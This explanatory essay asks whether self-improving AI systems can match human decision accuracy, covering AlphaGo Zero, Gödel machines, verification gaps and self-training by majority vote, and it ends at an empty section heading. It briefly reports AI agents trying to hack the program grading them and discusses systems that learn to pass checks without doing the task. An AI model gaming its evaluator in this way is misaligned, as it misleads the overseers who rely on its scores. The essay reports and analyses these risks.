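# Whether self-improving AI systems can reliably match or exceed human decision-making accuracy

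## What it means for a machine to improve itself and to decide reliably

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a change to a system, made by the system itself or by a model like it, that raises the system's later performance. Programs in the 1950s already got better at a board game by playing it, and self-improvement is now an ordinary part of how companies build AI. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the RAND research institute, that several leading AI companies report that AI generates most of their new code. If systems can improve in this way, they might come to decide as accurately as people do, and people might come to depend on them. But a system can be right as often as a person and still be unsafe to rely on. The term "self-improvement" also covers several processes that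 differ in how much the system does itself.

### What changes when a system improves itself

Most current systems have two parts. One is a language model, a large neural network that produces text and whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its weights. The other is the scaffold: the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write this as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the weights, Σ for the scaffold and t for the moment in time. Self-improvement is then an update,

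Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁…Aₜ, E),

in which E is a signal that the system produced by running on some task (a test result, say, or a critique of its own answer, or a proposed edit) and U is the rule that turns the signal into a lasting change. "Lasting" matters here. A chatbot that picks up a user's preferences during a conversation and loses them at the end has adapted, but by this definition it has not improved itself.

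A system may change its scaffold, such as its prompts or control code, while its weights stay the same. It reads the current prompts or code, proposes an edit, runs the edited version on some tasks and keeps the edit if the results are better. This process best fits the phrase "changing its own programming", and coding agents that rewrite their own code are its most literal form. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, and more dependent on context.

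Changes to the weights work less directly. The system produces attempts at a task, or judgements of such attempts, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This is slower and more expensive, and it changes the model's behaviour broadly. Ren and colleagues call this an indirect mode of self-improvement, because the system's behaviour shapes the data while a separate optimisation procedure makes the changes. The model changes its own programming only in a loose sense, since people usually wrote and started the software that adjusts the weights.

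In another form of self-improvement, a model helps developers build its successor. It writes code, runs experiments or prepares training data, and its own weights and scaffold need not change. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The models' share of the work has grown. The same article reports Anthropic's claim of September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development. By "leads" Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

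People often use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely, and AI companies disagree about what it means. According to the Los Angeles Times, some apply it whenever AI gives any feedback on a model's improvement, and others only when AI does the whole job alone. It is more useful to call self-improvement recursive only when each improved version is also better at making the next improvement. A model may improve in each of ten rounds of the same training procedure without recursion in this sense, if by the tenth round it is no better at producing improvements than it was at the start. The mathematician I. J. Good described the recursive kind in the 1960s when he wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design more capable machines, which do the same in turn.

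In nearly all of this work, people still choose the goal and the test. A learning system needs a way to check whether an answer was right, which researchers call a verifier. It can be a test suite, the rules of a game, a later event, a human judge or another model. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, stored its own problem-solving rules as code that it could edit and try out, but Ren and colleagues write that its practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. The Gödel Machine, a theoretical design published in 2003 by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also co-wrote the survey, relies on mathematical proof instead. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after it has proved that the change will raise its expected future reward.

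Current systems are much closer to EURISKO. Sarma and colleagues find that no publicly documented system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They add that AI developers publish no systematic figures on how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributes beyond labour.

### Accuracy, calibration and reliability

Decision accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right by a stated standard. People usually question that standard too little. For example, a bank that judges its loan decisions by whether borrowers repay never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so its measured accuracy covers only the loans it made.

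Many decisions rest on a probability rather than a yes or no. The usual measure of accuracy for these is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. The squaring also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which the forecaster cannot change, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

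Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency, so that 80% of the claims someone makes at 80% confidence are true. It is desirable, but it isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 300 days in 1,000, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says "90%" on 250 of the days, and it rains on 225 of them. On the other 750 days she says "10%", and it rains on 75. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she has a better Brier score, 0.09, because she can distinguish the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

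Reliability is how consistent, robust and predictable a system's performance is, and how limited the harm from its failures is. It is distinct from the system's average success rate, which does not show it. Researchers have divided reliability into as many as twelve metrics.

A bank might test two systems on 1,000 loan applications and find that each decides 900 correctly. One, the patterned system, gets all 900 typed applications right and all 100 handwritten ones wrong. The other, the scattered system, makes 100 mistakes that could fall on any application, and nothing in the application or the system's answer identifies them.

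With the patterned system, the bank can easily reduce errors by sending the 100 handwritten forms to a loan officer. The system makes no mistakes on the other 900. If the officer is right nine times in ten, only ten of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, and accuracy rises from 90% to 99%.

The same remedy does not help the scattered system. The bank can send the officer 100 forms, but it has no way of choosing the right ones, so on average the system would have got only ten of them wrong. Ninety mistakes remain among the other 900 forms, and the officer adds ten of her own, which brings the total back to 100. Even an officer who never made a mistake would raise the bank's accuracy only to 91%. To catch every error, someone would have to check every form, which would seem to defeat the purpose of the system.

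Much of this depends on the pattern being recognisable. Someone has to know beforehand that handwriting is the problem and keep sorting the forms. If nobody does, and the share of handwritten forms rises to 40%, the patterned system's accuracy drops to 60% while the scattered system's stays at 90%. Some random errors can also be reduced by repetition. If the scattered system gave a new answer on each run, with an independent one-in-ten chance of error, the bank could run it three times and take the majority answer, which would be right 97.2% of the time. Repetition does not help if the system makes the same mistake on the same form every time.

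Confidence scores can show the bank which forms to check, as handwriting does in the example, but only if they drop on the forms the system is about to get wrong. If the scattered system attached 90% confidence to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the bank would still not know which forms to pull. If its confidence dropped on the answers it got wrong, the bank could recognise those errors and treat the system like the patterned one.

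### Which human?

A claim that a machine matches "human accuracy" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. The average member of the public is a fair comparison for recognising faces but a low bar for reading X-rays. For most professional decisions, the natural comparison is with an expert, although experts vary, and an expert with an hour and the full file sets a different standard from the same expert at the end of a shift.

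A panel is a harder standard to match than a single person. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time, so a machine with 85% accuracy would be more accurate than any one of them but less accurate than the panel. Real colleagues share training and blind spots, so the gain from combining their judgments is usually smaller. Panels also make accuracy harder to measure, because in many fields the only available "right answer" is what a panel of experts agreed on. A machine scored against that answer can at best tie with the panel, and any disagreement counts as an error, even if the machine detected something the experts missed.

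A machine can also be compared with a person who uses AI. This comparison matters most to anyone deciding whether to take the human out of the process, but the baseline changes because each new model affects the person's accuracy. Keeping the human is not always better, since a person can catch a machine's errors or overrule its correct answers, and the accuracy of the pair depends on which happens more often. Two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same machine because one compared it with a doctor working alone and the other with a doctor using it.

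### The makers and the made

People argued about whether a machine could exceed what its makers put into it long before self-improving machines were practical. Ada Lovelace framed the question in 1843, in her notes to a memoir she had translated on the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If this was true of machines in general, a machine's judgement could only reproduce someone's instructions.

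The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in several ways. He argued that she had described the evidence in front of her, not the limits of machinery. The Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine, and if any of those could learn, the Engine could too. Turing also said that machines frequently surprised him. He blamed the contrary view on an assumption he thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to make, that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all of its consequences at once. Because people don't see every consequence of what they know, a person can write every line of a program without knowing what it will do.

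Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments and partly with orders in a symbolic language. By observing the results of its own behaviour, such a machine "can modify its own programmes so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". This seems paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to fix how it will react whatever happens to it. Turing answered that the rules that change are more modest than the rules that govern the changes, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. He accepted that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine. He also accepted that some unreliability comes with the ability to learn, because if learned processes gave complete certainty of result, the machine could not unlearn them. He said he had no very convincing positive arguments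 for his view.

Nine years later, in 1959, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported a working example: a computer that could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who had written its program. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position by adding up weighted features such as the advantage in pieces, and worked backwards, assuming its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not the weights.

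One of the learning methods in Samuel's program was little more than memorization. The program stored positions from past games with the scores it had calculated for them. When a stored position came up at the end of a new three-move search, its score already reflected a search three moves ahead, so the new search effectively looked six moves ahead. This depth could increase as the program stored more positions. The program could also play both sides, which Samuel found especially useful early in learning.

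Samuel's program was compared with Samuel himself, who was far from a checkers master. He had picked checkers partly because it has a definite goal and known rules, and he remarked that many economically important problems lack such rules. He also had to specify that having more pieces than the opponent is good. With that one sign reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. Ren and colleagues do not count Samuel's program as a fully self-improving system, since its learning algorithm never changed. It meets the looser definition because it altered itself and played better afterwards, but its self-improvement was not recursive.

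Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw a warning in the checkers programs, whose learning time he put at 10 to 20 hours. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He thought this could happen if machines were merely faster than people, even if they were no cleverer. People might in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, he allowed, but they might understand it only long after the machine had finished, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

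Wiener's examples were about badly stated goals. A factory that automates for maximum output may fill its warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy, and bankrupt the owner before he finds out. A machine that learns to fight nuclear war has to learn from war games, because it cannot practice in a real one. If the scoring of the game differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He was less gloomy about how machines compared with the human brain in ability. He thought that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain was better, though that level might keep rising.

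Samuel replied in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. He argued that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He seems to have kept his low opinion of Wiener's 1960 article. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a later set of comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel called that paper level-headed and contrasted it with what Wiener wrote afterwards.

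Samuel's account of where a machine's aims come from is hard to fault for the machines of 1960, but it does not refute most of Wiener's argument, because Wiener had already assumed that people supply the purpose. He worried that they would supply the wrong one and notice too late. Samuel's own example of give-away checkers shows this on a small scale, since a program with no will of its own follows its instructions exactly and gets steadily worse at what its author wanted. The author would notice within a game or two, because anyone can see who has won at checkers. Samuel's assurance is weaker where the outcome takes years to appear or people disagree about what counts as winning.

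## The case that learning from outcomes takes machines past human accuracy

Samuel's checkers program could learn because every game ended in a result that nobody had to interpret. Optimists about self-improving machines generalize from this and think that wherever the outcomes of decisions can be scored, a machine can learn to decide better than any person and then keep improving. Their argument has four steps.

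1. Limited experience, fatigue and inconsistency hold down the accuracy of human decisions.
2. A system that learns from scored outcomes can gather far more experience than a person can, and it does not tire.
3. Each round of learning improves the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, and the better policy then produces better data for the next round.
4. So where outcomes have a score, machines pass people and go on improving.

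Machines can get far more practice than people. Someone who played ten games of Go every day for fifty years would finish with about 180,000 games, while the program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million against itself in three days. But quantity alone doesn't make anyone better. A driver with forty years of experience isn't twice as good as one with twenty. The argument depends mostly on the claim that each round of learning improves the data for the next, and AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example of this.

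### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo, which learned first from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself. In March 2016, a version known as AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without human games. The program had the rules of Go and began by playing at random.

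It contains a single neural network. Given a board position s, the network returns two things, which the paper writes as

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

Here p is a probability for each possible move, in effect a list of suggestions, and v is an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's weights, θ, start out random, so p and v are useless at first.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search instead of just playing the move the network rates most probable. The search looks ahead from the current position 1,600 times. For each move, it records the network's original probability P, the number of times N it has tried the move, and Q, the average of the network's estimates for the positions that followed. Each new look-ahead takes the move with the highest value of Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N). The search therefore favours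 moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.1. If U is exactly P/(1 + N) and an untried move has a Q of zero, A starts with a score of 0.6 and B with 0.1, so the search explores A first. After two look-aheads, A's average estimate is −0.2 and its score has dropped to −0.2 + 0.6/3 = 0. B's score is still 0.1, so the search tries B. If the resulting position is estimated at +0.3, B's score rises to 0.3 + 0.1/2 = 0.35. If B's estimates stay high in later look-aheads, it ends up with most of the visits, even though the network gave A the higher probability.

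The program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, and picks its move from those. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Each position from the game then becomes a training example, paired with its π and its z. A training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the quantity

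l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the network's prediction of the winner, much like a Brier score on a different scale. The term −π·log p is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, and c‖θ‖² penalises large weights to keep the network from merely memorising its examples. The adjusted network then guides the search in the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

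### Why each turn of the cycle should help

Searching ahead exposes mistakes in the network's initial suggestions, so π usually favours better moves than p does. Training pulls p towards π, and the network learns to suggest immediately moves that previously took 1,600 look-aheads to find. The next search starts from these better suggestions and can examine positions further ahead. Samuel's program did something similar when it stored positions with their calculated scores, but a stored score helped only if exactly that position came up again, whereas a neural network can apply what it has learned to similar positions.

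The search relies on the network's own estimates, so a network that only copied its search could grow more and more confident in a mistake. Game results correct estimates that are too high or too low over many games, because the rules of Go determine the winner regardless of what the network estimated. Self-play also supplies a well-matched opponent at every stage. A beginner who played only Lee Sedol would lose every game and learn little about which moves were better than others.

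Computer scientists call the general method policy iteration. For small problems, they have proved that if one can evaluate a policy exactly and then improve on it in every situation, the new policy is never worse than the old one. A neural network only approximates both steps, so it has no such guarantee. Earlier researchers had suggested that this kind of training could cycle without making progress or erase what the program had already learned. As a safeguard, a new version of AlphaGo Zero took over generating training games only if it won at least 55% of its games against the best version so far. Silver and colleagues saw smooth progress and neither of the predicted problems.

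"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" tested how much AlphaGo Zero's network had learned from its searches by having it play without them. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The final AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search. Without search, always playing the move its network gave the highest probability, it rated 3,055. That is far lower, but still close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and beat the European champion in 2015.

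### The results, and what human examples were worth

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours it played the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of that match, and won all 100 games. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This network beat AlphaGo Master, a program that used the same basic method but also drew on human games. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

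A side experiment matters more to the argument about human accuracy than the match scores do. DeepMind trained another network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues had warned that expert data may limit the performance of systems that learn to copy it, and in this experiment the network that copied experts more accurately ended up playing worse.

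AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", long chases across the board that end in the capture of a group of stones, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

Two months after the Go paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that nearly the same method worked for chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The new program, AlphaZero, dropped the techniques that relied on the symmetry of a Go board, and it kept updating one network instead of using the 55% test. It surpassed the champion chess program, Stockfish, after four hours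 of training and the champion shogi program, Elmo, after less than two. Those times are a little misleading because 5,000 chips were producing games at once, so the four hours of chess took 20,000 chip-hours.

| Program | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days of training) | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
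| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Machines had already surpassed people at chess before AlphaZero. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, using a very fast search and features that human grandmasters had helped to design. AlphaZero played better still without grandmasters' help, and it examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for the chess program Stockfish. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to show that a game-player can be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go.

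AlphaZero's self-improvement was not recursive, since the training procedure stayed as its programmers had written it.

### From games to everything with a score

David Silver, who led the work on both programs, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, have since argued that the same approach will work far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of AI agents "will acquire superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience". Language models have so far learned mainly from what people wrote. In *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, Crouse (2025) quotes them as saying that in mathematics, coding and science, what can still be extracted from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit". The Go experiment showed the same kind of limit on learning from human data.

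Silver and Sutton want agents that live in long streams of experience instead of short conversations, act on the world in ways other than talking to people, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Most important for accuracy, they want the agents' rewards to come from the environment and not from a person's judgement made in advance. Suppose a company trains an assistant that gives advice on blood pressure. It could pay doctors to rate each piece of advice, or it could measure the patients' blood pressure three months later. The doctors' ratings arrive sooner, but a doctor won't reward good advice that she thinks is bad, so the assistant will tend to learn what doctors already believe, a bias that the measurements don't have.

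Sutton and Silver have long argued along these lines. In a 2019 essay, Sutton maintained that the biggest advances in AI came from machines with a great deal of computing power and little built-in human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Two years later, he, Silver and two colleagues proposed that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", a phrase Sutton repeats in a set of lecture slides. Silver illustrated the idea at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum with a sped-up film of a baby crawling around a room and picking up toys, Physics World reported. Turing's "child machine" was to learn in a similar way.

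Part of this programme is already standard practice. Developers give a language model a problem whose answer can be checked, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and reinforce whichever of its many attempts succeed. Repeated attempts serve some of the same purpose as search did in Go, because they turn up answers better than the model's typical one. If a model solves a problem on only 5% of its attempts, 64 independent attempts will include at least one success about 96% of the time, and training can then reinforce that success.

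A model can't learn from outcomes if it never succeeds. This is one reason language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, start with human data. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because one player still wins each game, but a program that types random characters will practically never write working code. Training on human text gets the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, and it can then learn from outcomes. This is consistent with the optimistic argument, which requires human data only as a starting point.

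### Machines that design machines

Even then, people would still be writing the training procedures. I. J. Good expected machines to take over this work too, starting an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

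The argument is very short and depends largely on its definition. A machine that surpasses people at everything will surpass them at machine design, but this doesn't explain how anyone would build the first one. Good expected it to be a large artificial neural network that learned by positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor who taught it much as one teaches a child. He had sketched the whole route in an earlier piece, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and only a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. In a note to the same piece, Good proposed that people would tend to say a machine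 had made a "judgement" when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He thought reinforcement was likely to produce such judgements.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. A few years later, in a passage that Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes, he said only that it was more probable than not within the twentieth century. Being wrong about the date does not refute the argument, but the step from "better designers" to "explosion" is a weaker point. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of a machine's ability, and each later redesign adds 80% as much as the one before. The total gain can never exceed 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 points, however many generations follow. If each redesign instead adds 120% as much as the one before, the gain after ten generations is about 260 points and still accelerating. Every new machine might be a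 better designer than the last in both cases, but in the first, the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the designers' ability. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he also allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and called it "odds on" that it did not.

Some people who run AI companies now say that the process Good described has begun. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is perhaps the most explicit. In January 2026 he predicted that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". His November essay,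 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes AI "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain".

Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing that his company's products are this capable. But he uses the claim to argue for slowing down, and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He is optimistic about what machines will be able to do, but much less so about the consequences. His claim is about speed, which researchers can try to measure, and he does not say that AI already designs its successors alone.

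### What the argument takes for granted

The argument depends on a score that people can trust. In Go, no move can change how the rules count territory, so a program can win more games only by playing better. In other areas, the score has to measure what people want, and the system must have no easier way to raise it than deciding well. Amodei's September essay itself describes a group of AI agents that tried to hack into the program grading them.

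The case also depends on having many trials. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games because each game was short and used little electricity. It could look ahead because the rules of Go specify exactly which position each move leads to. A company choosing where to build a factory has no such rules. It gets one result, years later, and never finds out how the other sites would have done.

Finally, the environment has to stay much the same, so that what worked in training still works in use. The rules of Go stayed the same throughout training, but people have since beaten superhuman Go programs by playing in ways that self-play never produced. A lender faces more change, because borrowers lose their jobs in a recession, and some learn what to write on an application to get the lender's system to approve it.

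## The case that a system can improve only what it can check

AlphaGo Zero improved because the rules of Go determined who had won each game. Many researchers think the need for such a check limits self-improvement in general. In their view, practice and computing power can make a system's decisions as accurate as the check it trains against, but no more accurate. Past that point, the system gets better at passing the check without getting better at the task.

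### Proof as the check

The strictest possible check is a mathematical proof, which the Gödel machine requires before it rewrites any of its own code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the machine a program with two parts. One part acts on the world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, the ways its environment may respond and what counts as reward. The machine's utility, u, is the total reward it can expect between now and the end of its life. The search produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, until it finds a proof that

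u(rewrite now) > u(do not rewrite now).

The machine then carries out the rewrite.

A machine that skips a rewrite keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any rewrite it might find later. Suppose a rewrite would add 5 points of reward but delete the proof searcher, which would otherwise take another hour to find a rewrite worth 20 points. The machine cannot prove that the first rewrite is the better choice, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available to it, provided its axioms are consistent.

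Some proofs of this kind are easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one subroutine and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to make. The machine only has to show that its expected reward is higher with the change than without it, which doesn't require calculating the expected reward.

Proofs about real tasks are much harder. To prove that a new rule for approving loans will raise a bank's profits, the machine would need axioms that describe borrowers' behavior precisely enough to derive the rule's effect, and nobody has such axioms. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can use any assumption that people can state formally, but a proof from assumptions about borrowers shows only that the rule is better if borrowers behave as assumed.

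Logic also limits what a system can prove. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to skip some helpful rewrites because no proof exists, and others because it can't find the proof in time. Schmidhuber accepts this and replies that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is not quite convincing, because engineers often adopt changes on evidence rather than proof, for example by trying a change on a thousand cases and keeping it if the results are better.

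The machine also has difficulty proving that a successor will make only good rewrites. Suppose the machine reasons from a set of axioms, A, and considers a successor that uses the same axioms but reasons faster. The successor will make a further rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is good. To conclude from this that every further rewrite will be good, the machine needs the premise that everything A proves is true. But if A could prove that premise, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. The machine could check every later rewrite itself, but that would defeat much of the purpose of a faster successor. It could instead choose a successor with weaker axioms, which A might be able to prove sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

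Schmidhuber notes that a valid proof in favour of a rewrite also covers all the later rewrites that follow from it. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the machine could find such a proof when the later rewrites depend on the soundness of A. His optimality theorem also assumes that A is consistent. Mathematicians have the same problem with arithmetic. They trust it largely because they have used it for a long time without finding a contradiction, which is evidence of consistency but not proof.

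Ren and colleagues describe the Gödel machine as the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement. The systems people have built use weaker checks, and some language models check their own answers.

### How much a model gains by checking itself

Developers have a practical reason to let models check themselves. People are expensive, and once a model matches the experts in a field, few people can tell it which of its answers are wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured what a model can gain without them. The model writes many answers to each question and scores them, the researchers discard the answers with low scores, and the model trains on the rest. The generation-verification gap is the average quality of the answers that remain, minus the average quality of all the answers:

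gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here f is the model that answers and g is the model that checks. In self-improvement, they are the same model. J is average quality, usually the share of correct answers, and f[w(û_g)] stands for the answers from f after filtering or reweighting them by the scores from g.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 40 are right. Its check keeps 36 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 66.7% (36 of 54) among the answers kept, a gap of 26.7 percentage points. If the check instead kept 90% of both the right and the wrong answers, the gap would be zero, however confident its scores were.

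If training reproduces the quality of the filtered answers to within an error ε, the gain from one round of self-improvement differs from the gap by at most ε. This makes precise the view that the verifier sets the limit, but its weakness is the assumption that ε is small.

Song and colleagues collected 128 answers to each question from models of several sizes. The results for the Qwen-2 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, show how much the gap depends on the task. (A model's size is its number of weights, in billions.)

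| Model size | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87% | 0.04 points | 0.62% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 29.09% | 0.79 points | 2.09% | −0.07 points |
| 72 billion | 41.45% | 0.28 points | 8.82% | 16.99 points |

On trivia questions, checking their own answers hardly helped models of any size. A model that doesn't know who wrote a book is unlikely to recognise the right name. Sudoku is different, because finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires looking for repeated digits. The largest model nearly tripled its accuracy on four-by-four puzzles by filtering its own solutions. The smaller models gained nothing, which shows that a task can be easier to check than to do and still be too hard for a particular model to check.

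The gains also ran out when Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The models' answers also became less varied, and after several rounds a model was less likely to get a problem right even once in many attempts. The researchers suggest that the models could not recognise rare correct answers and so were trained to stop giving them. These models are small by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may check their own answers better. With a suitable method of checking, the tested models that had been trained with more computing power closed a larger share of the distance to perfect accuracy.

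### What a majority vote can teach

A model can also check itself by answering the same question several times and treating its most common answer as correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model picks the right one 70% of the time, independently on each try. The majority of three tries is right if all three are right (probability 0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the probability that the majority is right is 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2%.

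Voting therefore helps on the first question and hurts on the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for any number of tries. If each try is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If there are only two possible answers and each try is right less than half the time, it approaches zero.

If training makes the model answer each question as accurately as its majority vote did, each further round makes its most common answer more common. Over three rounds, accuracy on the first question rises from 70% to 78.4%, 88.0% and 96.0%, while accuracy on the second falls from 40% to 35.2%, 28.4% and 19.7%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy rises from 55% to 58.2% after two rounds, so someone who stopped there would report that self-training works. With more rounds, it falls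 towards 50% as the model becomes certain of all its answers, half of which are wrong.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that training a model on its majority answer pushes the probability of its most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

When a question has many possible answers, voting can work even if the model is wrong more often than right. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each 10% of the time, the right answer will win almost every vote with enough tries. This helps to explain why voting does well in mathematics, where most problems have many possible wrong answers. Voting would do worse on a question that most people get wrong in the same way, because most of the text the model learned from would contain the same mistake.

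### Gains followed by collapse

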